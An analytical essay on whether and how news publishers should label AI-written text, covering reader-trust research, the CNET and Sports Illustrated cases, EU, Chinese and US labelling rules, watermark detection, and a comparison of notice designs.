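Readers' comfort rises by 9 points when a human oversees AI's work, and by another 22 when a journalist is in charge instead. A notice stating only that the newsroom used AI could describe either arrangement, so it leaves out the difference that matters most to these readers.

Although 77 percent of respondents said they used news every day, only 19 percent saw AI labels daily. That share ranged from 6 percent in Britain to about a third in Japan and Argentina. About 15 percent said they often or always suspected AI in unlabeled stories.

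The 2026 *Digital News Report*, a larger annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covered 97,520 people in 48 markets. Its questions on AI were about chatbots as a source of news. Ten percent of respondents used one for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Twenty percent trusted chatbots' answers, while 37 percent trusted news overall. A label naming ChatGPT may therefore make readers associate a newspaper's article with a source they trust less than news in general.

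### Does openness earn trust?

The argument that disclosure earns trust depends on readers valuing openness about how news is made and trusting publishers more for it. American survey answers support the first premise, but in experiments AI labels have mostly lowered trust or left it unchanged. Toff and Simon call this a dilemma, because publishers who lose trust by being open have less reason to be open. Opponents of labels can add that honest publishers lose trust while those who don't disclose their use of AI keep it.

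Research on workplaces has found a similar loss of trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they report that people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had relied on AI. According to AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, and clients placed 20 percent less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using it. These are percentages of a trust rating, so they can't be compared directly with the effect sizes from the news experiments.

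Schilke and Reimann also tested softer disclosures, such as a note that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result, and trust still fell. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, readers did not reliably rate headlines lower when AI had only polished them. The results may differ because Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person or firm, while Altay and Gilardi asked about a headline.

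In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment in which participants judged a person described in a short scenario. Learning that the person used AI made the work seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. If trust falls because using AI seems unusual, the effect should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary tool, but Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether it will.

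One counterexample measured behaviour as well as opinions. The Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* describes a game by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in which strangers read a message from another player and decided how much real money to send. A label saying AI had helped with the message did not reduce the money they sent or their ratings of the sender's trustworthiness. News readers may behave differently because they rely on a publisher to find out the facts.

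### What exposure costs

Supporters of disclosure can reply that people lose more trust if they hide their AI use and are found out than if they disclose it. In the experiments by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell furthest when someone else revealed that a person had used AI. This is a weaker claim than the original one, since disclosure still lowers trust instead of earning it.

Even the weaker claim depends on how likely exposure is. If *d* is the trust a publisher loses by disclosing, *e* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure, then disclosure is the better policy for preserving trust when

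$$d < p \times e$$

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls more when AI use is exposed than when it is disclosed. If, for illustration, exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure, a publisher still keeps more trust on average by hiding its use of AI unless the chance of exposure is above one in three.

That chance grows with the number of articles. If each undisclosed article has a 1 percent chance of exposure, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* articles gives the publisher away is

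$$p = 1 - 0.99^n$$

If each undisclosed AI-written article has an independent 1 percent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 10 percent for 10 articles, 34 percent for 41 and 63 percent for 100. A newsroom that publishes hundreds therefore takes a much larger risk than a freelancer who submits one. Detection tools are also improving, which raises the risk for each article, including old ones that anyone can still check. The case for disclosure grows with the number of articles if readers lose a fixed amount of trust in a publisher that discloses, however many labels they see, but the loss may not be fixed.

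In 2023, two American publishers corrected or removed articles after the technology site Futurism reported AI-generated material on their websites. In January, Futurism reported that CNET, a consumer-technology publisher, had been running financial explainers written by AI under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to open the byline to learn this. CNET paused the project, reviewed the 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. In November, Futurism reported that the Sports Illustrated website had carried product reviews by authors who did not exist, with portraits that another website had offered for sale as AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the reviews and ended its partnership with the company that supplied them. The supplier maintained that people had written the text.

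The CNET and Sports Illustrated cases don't show how much harm came from hiding AI use itself. Errors in more than half of CNET's AI articles would have embarrassed it even if all the articles had been prominently labeled, and Sports Illustrated would have had to explain its invented reviewers even if people had written every word. The Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this*, a 2026 article on efforts to prove who or what wrote a text, says that the consequences of an accusation of AI use often stem from related problems such as invented quotations or plagiarism.

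The known cases also involve only publishers who were caught, so they are weak evidence of how likely a publisher is to be caught. Russell and colleagues found AI text across American newspapers and very little disclosure of it, which suggests that many publishers consider the risk acceptable or have not thought about it. A journalists' union in Athens has had an AI code of ethics since 2025, yet disclosure in Greece "remains the exception", according to the *Digital News Report 2026*, as quoted by iMEdD Lab.

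Schilke and Reimann point out that the penalty falls selectively on people who comply with a disclosure policy, even when their work is just as good. They think strict enforcement, for example with AI detectors, can make people comply because they fear exposure. So whether honesty is in a publisher's interest depends partly on enforcement, and that could change even if readers' attitudes don't.

### Information for judging the text

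Readers usually can't tell from the prose whether a machine wrote an article. The second argument for disclosure is that readers need the publisher to tell them, because knowing who or what wrote the text helps them judge how far to trust it.

Opponents of disclosure argue that readers can't judge an article's accuracy from an AI label. An editor may have checked every line of an AI-written article, while a journalist may have hurriedly written an unlabeled one from a press release. The objection holds for any single article, but a label could still be a useful clue if AI-written articles contained errors more often than others. Nobody has measured whether they do when newsrooms have edited the text.

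Defenders of disclosure can answer that readers can use information in ways other than adjusting a rating, such as looking up sources, as the campus readers did. Similarly, the Reuters Institute found that 42 percent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. They were somewhat more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that verifying the story was one reason. These answers are self-reported, and the platforms differed by at most 9 points.

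What readers infer from an AI label also depends on what they already believe about newsrooms. Only 33 percent of the people surveyed by Simon and colleagues thought that editors always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57 percent among people who strongly trust the news and 19 percent among those who strongly distrust it. The label "AI-generated" may therefore lead one reader to assume that editors checked the article and another to assume that they didn't.

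A fuller notice can supply the missing facts. The Nielsen Norman Group reproduces one from KXAN, an American NBC affiliate, stating that the station's journalists gathered all the facts, AI helped convert the article into its present format, and staff edited and approved it. Readers can draw a reasonable conclusion from this, but only if they trust the station's account. The case for informing readers is therefore strongest for notices that describe reporting and checking, and weak for labels that name only the tool.

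### Misleading readers about the author

The third argument for disclosure doesn't depend on how readers rate the text. Readers who see no notice on a machine-written article tend to believe a person wrote it. The publisher knows this and could correct them with one sentence. If it is wrong to leave people with a false belief that matters to them when it is so easy to correct, publishers should disclose even if doing so loses them trust.

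Surveys offer evidence on whether readers hold the belief and care about it. More than four in five American participants wanted to know about AI use, which suggests that they care. It is less clear what they assume. In the six-country survey, 51 percent thought that news media always or often use generative AI, and 34 percent thought that journalists regularly use it to write the text of articles. Yet far fewer often suspect AI use in a particular story. Many people seem to know that newsrooms use AI without applying that knowledge to the article in front of them.

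Opponents of disclosure can fairly ask why AI should be different, since newspapers have never told readers everything about how an article was written. Sub-editors rewrite paragraphs, and officials sign columns that their staff drafted. Leaving these practices unmentioned misleads readers only if they assume such things don't happen.

This objection limits the duty to disclose but doesn't remove it, because readers' expectations vary by task. In the six-country survey, 55 percent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar under human oversight, 53 percent with translation, 33 percent with writing the text of an article and 19 percent with an artificial presenter or author. Almost no reader expects to be told about a spelling checker, but putting a reporter's name on an article written by a model does go against readers' expectations. Inventing the reporter, as in the Sports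 Illustrated case, is deception under any reading of the argument.

A harder objection is that disclosure can expose an article to prejudice. Some readers might trust an article less if they knew the reporter's religion, but few people would say that the newspaper must therefore publish the reporter's religion, even if most readers asked for it. If readers rate an accurate article lower merely because software drafted it, a publisher might argue that withholding that fact protects the article from a similar bias.

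The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reporter has an interest in privacy and fair treatment and a language model has no comparable claim. A byline is also meant to identify who wrote the article. Whether readers are prejudiced or sensibly cautious depends on the error rate, which is unknown, so publishers have no grounds to assume prejudice, especially when that assumption benefits them. On this view, the disclosure penalty strengthens the case for telling readers, since a fact that changes their judgement evidently matters to them.

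Experiments can't disprove a duty not to mislead readers, but they can show which notices fail to meet it. Readers seem to take a bare AI label to mean that no journalist was involved, so putting one on an article that a journalist supervised corrects the false belief that a person wrote it but creates the false belief that nobody supervised it.

### Someone to answer for errors

The remaining argument for disclosure concerns mistakes in articles. A reader who finds one needs someone to report it to, and an editor needs to know how it arose to look for others like it. According to this argument, disclosure records AI's part in the work and prevents a publisher from treating the software's mistakes as nobody's responsibility.

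Many editors would say that the person responsible matters more than the tool. They would argue that a publisher is responsible for everything it prints, and that a note about AI changes nothing, except perhaps by offering an excuse. An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East similarly argues that a writer who vets the text and stands by every word should not, in theory, have to worry that AI was involved. Readers also seem to think that much depends on the organisation. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, 43 percent expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets will use AI, and 28 percent expected small ones.

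The CNET case supports both sides to some extent. The company's editors were responsible for the explainers and had supposedly checked them, but dozens still needed correcting, so making editors responsible doesn't guarantee that they do the work. CNET could, however, review all 77 articles because it knew which ones the software had written. A newsroom can keep that record internally without telling readers. A public notice also lets outsiders check the articles, as Futurism did.

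Answerability therefore gives a stronger reason to name a responsible editor and keep records than to print the words "AI-generated". KXAN's note partly does this by saying that staff approved the article, but it doesn't name anyone. Experiments that measure readers' trust can't show whether such notes lead to faster corrections.

### When most writing involves AI

Every argument for labels also faces the objection that if nearly all articles involve some AI, readers will already assume it and learn nothing from a notice. In the six countries, the share of people who use generative AI at least weekly rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025, and journalists have probably used it at least as much as their readers.

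The objection that labels would be too common to be informative is a good one against labelling every use of AI, but it doesn't yet apply to AI-written text. By Pangram's count, only about one in eleven American newspaper articles contained any in the summer of 2025, so a label would still distinguish those articles from the rest. As the share rises, publishers could label only articles that a model drafted, or state how much of the text it wrote. They would then have to decide what counts as drafting when a reporter and a model pass paragraphs back and forth, a problem that a yes-or-no label ignores.

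Publishers could instead label human-written articles. If everyone labelled accurately, labelling all of them would give readers the same information as labelling every AI-written one. Writers have a reason to display a human label but hide an AI one, so the human label should spread without a law. However, dishonest writers would also want to display it.

Book authors have gone furthest, by labelling books as human-written. In the United States, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors certify that a person, not AI, wrote a book's text. In Britain, the Society of Authors launched a similar label in 2026 that relies on an honour code, according to The Blog Herald's *The Society of Authors just launched a label* (2026). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November 2026. The union's almost 3,000 members can use its mark if AI only assisted with tasks such as research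 and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

Critics of the "Human Authored" mark mainly ask how anyone would know that a human wrote the work. John Degen of the Canadian union responds in The Book (and Bird) Room's newsletter post *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026). He objects to the demand for absolute proof and to a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through AI detectors and publicise the results. That is a reasonable complaint about how critics treat authors. But without checks on the mark, readers still have only the author's word.

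News publishers are trying verification instead. In September 2026, the British trade publication Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, a tool for publishers that checks articles and images for signs of AI before publication and issues certificates. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, presents it as protection against publishing misleading AI content. Two months later, Press Gazette said it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as "human made". But Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, notes that a joint venture between Press Gazette and the company Flip-Pay backs the certificate, so the publication has a financial interest in the scheme that verifies it.

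Detectors also examine only the finished text. African Tech Roundup's *The badge says fully human* describes how a scanner on Substack, a newsletter platform, gave a "fully human" badge to work made with four AI tools whose use it could not detect. If the tools only helped with research, the badge might be accurate under the Canadian union's definition but still mislead a reader who took "fully" literally. A Reuters Institute article on approaches from metadata to detectors concludes that proving who wrote something is not easy.

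There is little evidence that readers would reward the mark on news, since a "no AI" label gained publishers little in the Trusting News experiment. That may change if readers come to assume that unmarked articles are machine-written. Writers without a certificate would then be suspected of using AI for work they did themselves. They would include people who don't belong to a writers' union and people whose prose a detector wrongly flags. Many in the last group may be writing in a second language, since detectors are especially unreliable for these writers, according to Fast Company Middle East.

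Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers adopted a model contract requiring disclosure of AI use instead of putting a mark on the cover. They told a news agency that a blanket "AI-free" sticker was unworkable. The contract lets a publisher hold an author to a statement about AI use, but readers learn of that use only if the publisher tells them.

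## Labelling rules in law and in newsrooms

Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the European Union have had to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. China has required labels on AI text since September 2025, even if a person has reviewed it. The United States has no federal labelling law for news, so newspapers there mostly decide for themselves, and a 2025 audit suggests they rarely tell readers when they use AI.

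### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, creates two duties for text. A company that offers an AI system must mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. An organisation that uses such a system must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a text that it publishes to inform them on matters of public interest. When a newspaper's reporters use a chatbot, the newspaper, not each reporter, must make this disclosure.

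The disclosure duty has an exception for text that has been through human review or editorial control, but only if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it.

| Did a person review the text? | Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require a reviewer with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

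The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, courts, health, the environment and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. A newspaper's AI summary of its own report on a town council decision needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it. The same rule applies to a lifestyle site's AI-altered article on diets and disease. A chatbot's news summary for one user needs no label, because nobody has published it.

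Older automated news systems, such as the template software that the Associated Press adopted in 2014, probably fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The marking duty also exempts minor work on existing text. According to the Commission, this covers grammar correction, light polishing, transcription and translation, but not summaries or rewrites that change a text's style and structure.

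A publisher that breaks the disclosure duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Which dates moved

The European Union amended the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed many of the Act's deadlines, but only one that affects text. Companies whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Newer systems had to comply from 2 August.

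The date for the disclosure duty did not change. Publishers don't have to label articles they published before 2 August 2026, but they must label an article that AI wrote before that date if they publish it afterwards without review.

The European Commission (2026) did not approve the content of the guidelines until 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. It said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered translations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

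### Marks for software

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can meet both duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code has a simpler way to show regulators that it complies.

The code relies mainly on two techniques for the marking duty. One is signed metadata, a record inside a file showing that AI made the content. Metadata works for a PDF or a Word document, but it is lost when a reporter pastes a chatbot's answer elsewhere. The other is a watermark in the wording itself, which survives copying.

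A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often has several good candidates for the next one. In a common watermarking design, a secret key divides the candidates into a favoured half and the rest at each step, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. In a text of *n* tokens without a watermark, about half should be favoured. If *k* of them are, the evidence for a watermark is

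$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose the model picks favoured tokens 60 percent of the time. In a 50-token text, *z* is 1.4, and unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in thirteen. At 200 tokens, *z* is 2.8, which unmarked text would match or exceed about one time in 430. At 800 tokens, roughly the length of the average American newspaper article in the 2025 audit, *z* is 5.7 and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore exempt texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

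Editing weakens the signal. If a journalist rewrites half of an 800-token article, the favoured share falls to about 55 percent and *z* to 2.8, the same as for an untouched text of 200 tokens. Articles that combine human and AI writing are therefore the hardest to identify.

Ordinary readers may get little direct benefit from these marks. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other kinds, the code allows companies to restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. There are also no agreed tests yet of how well a watermark has to work, so companies will begin with their own, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. The largest AI companies have signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

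### Labels for readers

Under the code, publishers should meet the disclosure duty with an icon or label built around the letters "AI". They can design their own or use a free EU icon, which comes in a plain version and in versions with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, people found the versions with a word clearer and easier to notice. The label on an article should be at the top, near the headline or in the publication details, and readers must be able to see it without clicking. A publisher may label only the part that AI wrote, such as a summary above a reporter's article.

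Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to tell people that a text is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. Readers are unlikely to separate the two, since people in several experiments rated the same text as less accurate when it had an AI label.

The code also defines the text that needs a label more narrowly than the Act does. Its definition covers only text that nobody has reviewed *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility, which is the last row of the table above. Under the Act, which a regulator would have to follow, text needs a label if it lacks either review or editorial responsibility. Taken literally, the code's definition would let a newspaper publish unreviewed AI articles without a label, because a newspaper always has a responsible publisher. That can't be the intention, since the Commission lists AI articles posted without review among its examples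 of text that doesn't qualify for the exception.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code on visible labels. Most are consultancies, advertising agencies and technology firms. The news publishers include Delfi and 15min in Lithuania and Dimokratia in Greece. Newspapers have little reason to sign, because the code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception.

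### China and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two labels. A service that generates text must display a visible label, in words or as a symbol, at the start, end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or in the surrounding interface. It must also add a label naming the service to the file's metadata.

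The Chinese rules also require platforms to check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata identifies AI content, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If only the user declares it, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds traces of AI without metadata or a declaration, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI content they post, and nobody may remove, forge or hide a label.

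In the United States, a federal bill called the AI Disclosure Act of 2023 would have put one fixed disclaimer on everything that generative AI produces, but Congress did not pass it. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large AI companies to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

The proposal closest to the European rule is New York's FAIR News Act, which two state legislators introduced in February 2026. As introduced, it would require news organisations to label material substantially written by generative AI and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. Any such law would face a constitutional challenge. In 1974, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. American courts have been more willing to accept compulsory factual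 notices in advertising, but they probably would not treat a news article the same way.

| | AI text that nobody checked | AI text that an editor checked | Duty on platforms that spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | label, if on a matter of public interest | no label needed | none under Article 50, only encouragement to keep marks |
| China | label | label | check metadata and add labels |
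| New York bill, as introduced | not allowed | label | none |

### What newsrooms do

Some news organisations wrote rules for generative AI before any law required them. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat a model's output as unvetted source material. But such rules seem to be the exception among smaller newspapers. Russell and colleagues estimated that 9.1 percent of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025 contained AI text. They checked 200 of the articles they had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5 percent) disclosed the use of AI.

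They also looked for AI policies on the websites of the 200 newspapers. Twelve newspapers allowed AI under conditions such as disclosure and fact-checking, two banned it, and 186 had no public policy. Both newspapers with a ban were in the sample because the detector had flagged one of their articles. That doesn't prove that a journalist broke the rule, since the detector can be wrong and a human-written article can quote an AI-written press release. The sample also excludes newspapers with no flagged articles, which may be stricter.

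The detector's errors have little effect on the overall estimate. It flagged five (0.1 percent) of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, only about one in ninety of the articles flagged in the main sample would be a mistake. Errors matter more for the news pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, where the detector flagged only 0.7 percent of articles and about one in seven of those flagged could be false alarms.

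AI text appeared in 1.7 percent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3 percent of articles in smaller ones. The share was above 15 percent at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1 percent at Hearst. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, it was 31 percent. At the three national newspapers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, and guest contributors such as politicians and executives were much more likely to use it than regular columnists.

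Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles that the detector had classed as fully AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. This is the closest available figure to an error rate for AI text in newspapers, though nobody knows which of the articles an editor had checked. Small newspapers use more AI and may also check their articles less, so part of the gap may come from the newsroom rather than the software.

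If those rates held across the whole audit, fully AI-generated articles would make up about 5 percent of the total but about a third of the articles with an invented claim, leaving aside articles of mixed authorship. Labelling them would therefore give readers a useful warning, at least in the American press of 2025.

Platforms have focused less on text than on pictures. The labelling policy Meta announced in 2024 covered realistic images, video and audio. In 2023 Amazon began asking authors who publish through Kindle whether AI had generated their text, but it did not pass the answers on to buyers. Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's AI text does not have to label it.

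### Whether readers would notice

Labels are better placed under the European rules than in most studies. Most of the German readers of diet advice missed or forgot a label below the text, and the EU code puts the label at the top. The Chinese measures allow a label at the end, where readers are likely to miss it.

Readers can still miss a label at the top. Bylines are there too, and about half of Waddell's readers missed or forgot them when there was no separate notice. A two-letter icon is also smaller than the sentences used in most experiments. The EU's user tests support the icon's wording, but people who know they are judging an icon look at it more carefully than people reading the news. The weakest placement the code allows is in the publication details, which many readers skip.

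The Commission doesn't accept an AI label in the terms of use, because people rarely read them. Yet under the exception for AI articles that an editor has reviewed, it lets publishers use the terms to name whoever holds editorial responsibility, which is the only information readers get about such an article.

### What the editorial exception hides

In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, readers seemed to take an unexplained AI label to mean that no journalist had been involved. In the European Union this is now close to the truth, because the law requires the label mainly on text that nobody reviewed. The label could become a warning there if publishers use it only for such text. An honest newsroom that also labels articles its editors have checked would lead readers to think that nobody had checked them.

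The drawback of the European rule's exception is that an unlabelled article may have been written by a reporter, or by a model and then approved by an editor. The six-country survey by Simon and colleagues showed that many readers care about the difference. Someone who thinks publishers have a duty not to mislead readers about authorship will find the European rule too weak.

There is still a reasonable case for the exception. It gives publishers a reason to check AI text, because checking lets them avoid a label that lowers trust, and it leaves articles unlabelled when an editor has already caught the errors. If review works, readers who wrongly assume a person wrote an article at least don't overestimate its accuracy.

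Much therefore depends on the quality of review. The invented site from the discussion of partial labelling has 60 human articles and 40 by AI. Suppose that its editors review 30 of the AI articles and label the other 10. A third of the 90 unlabelled articles are then AI-written. If review makes these as accurate as the human articles, a reader who thinks that people wrote all 90 still trusts them the right amount. If review leaves a gap of 36 percentage points, like the one between the AI and human articles that Russell and colleagues checked, the same reader overestimates the accuracy of the unlabelled articles by a third of that, or 12 points.

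Regulators will find it hard to tell a careful review from a careless one. CNET's AI-written explainers contained errors even though editors had supposedly checked them. A watermark or a detector can show that AI wrote an article, but AI authorship alone breaks no rule. The regulator also has to show that nobody reviewed the article properly, and that evidence is inside the newsroom. The code requires signatories without established editorial procedures to describe their review process, but not to record individual reviews.

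Guest opinion pieces are an especially awkward case. If a minister sends a newspaper a column that a chatbot drafted, and an editor checks the facts and publishes it, the exception probably applies, and readers will assume the words are the minister's own. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare their use of AI when they submit an article.

### What a missing label means

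Where disclosure is voluntary and rare, the absence of a label tells readers almost nothing. If 9.1 percent of American articles contain AI text and 3.5 percent of those carry a disclosure, the chance that an unlabelled article contains AI text is

$$\frac{0.091 \times 0.965}{1 - 0.091 \times 0.035} \approx 0.088$$

That is 8.8 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for an article picked at random. The few existing labels do little to make unlabelled articles more reliable, so readers would be wrong to trust those articles any more than before.

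A law with fines should raise the share of labelled articles, but it also gives readers more reason to assume that a person wrote any article without a label. That assumption is riskier in China, where the rules aim to cover nearly all AI text on platforms. Text copied out of a chatbot carries no metadata, so a platform must rely on users to disclose it or on its own detector, and readers may mistake the AI posts it misses for human writing.

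When a detector wrongly flags a person's post as AI-generated, the author is likely to lose credibility, as journalists' headlines did when Altay and Gilardi mislabelled them. China's "suspected" label at least shows that the detection is uncertain. But Lin and Zhang found that a "detected" label raised belief in misleading posts. AI labels had no such effect in a larger Chinese experiment, but a regulator still shouldn't assume that such wording makes people cautious.

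### Five designs compared

Lawmakers and editors can choose among five kinds of notice, and can combine them.

| Design | Does it say who checked the text? | Can outsiders verify it? | Status in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | no | partly, with detectors | required in the EU for unreviewed text, and in China |
| Label graded by AI's role | no | hardly | optional wording on the EU icon |
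| Note on human review | yes | only with newsroom records | not required in the EU or China |
| List of sources | no | yes, by opening the links | not required in the EU or China |
| Detail on demand | if the detail includes it | depends on the detail | optional extra layer on the EU icon |

A yes-or-no label is the easiest kind to legislate for. Regulators can define it, platforms can keep it attached to a text, and readers have only one symbol to learn. But it puts the same mark on very different articles, and readers then rate both true and false ones lower. It also fits badly with how journalists now work, since many of the flagged articles in the American audit mixed human and AI writing.

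When labels are graded by AI's role, publishers have a reason to choose the mildest wording, which readers studied by Merle and colleagues found the most credible. Outsiders can rarely prove that the label is wrong.

The boundaries between labels are also unclear. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an earlier draft of the EU code classed AI summaries of human-written text as "AI-assisted". The Commission's guidelines call the same thing an "AI-generated summary". A newspaper that summarises its own reports with a chatbot could justify using either of the EU icon's two words.

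A note that a person reviewed the text gives readers the fact that most affects how far they should trust it. In the Trusting News experiment, fuller notices of this kind also won back some trust. But a careless newsroom can print the same note as a careful one. The note would be more informative if publishers faced consequences for printing a false one, and the European definition of review could serve as the standard. A rule could let publishers leave off the AI icon only if they printed a note naming the editor who checked the article. This would close much of the gap that the exception leaves, though editors who think a publisher answers equally for all its text would object to singling out AI.

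A list of sources is the only design that lets readers check a text without relying on the publisher's word. It suits articles that a model has assembled from published reports, like those in Toff and Simon's experiment, where a list reduced the loss of trust caused by the label. It is less useful for original reporting, which depends on interviews, sometimes with people the journalist has promised not to name. Newsrooms also can't rely on the software to compile the list, because AI assistants often got their sources wrong in the EBU's tests.

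Detail on demand, which the EU code encourages, keeps the visible notice short and puts the rest behind a click. Publishers may put the important part behind that click too, where most readers will miss it, as they missed the hidden notice in the second Trusting News experiment. The EU code reduces this risk by requiring the letters "AI" to be visible at once. But it leaves any account of what AI did to the text to the optional layer, and it doesn't call for publishers to say there whether anyone checked the result.
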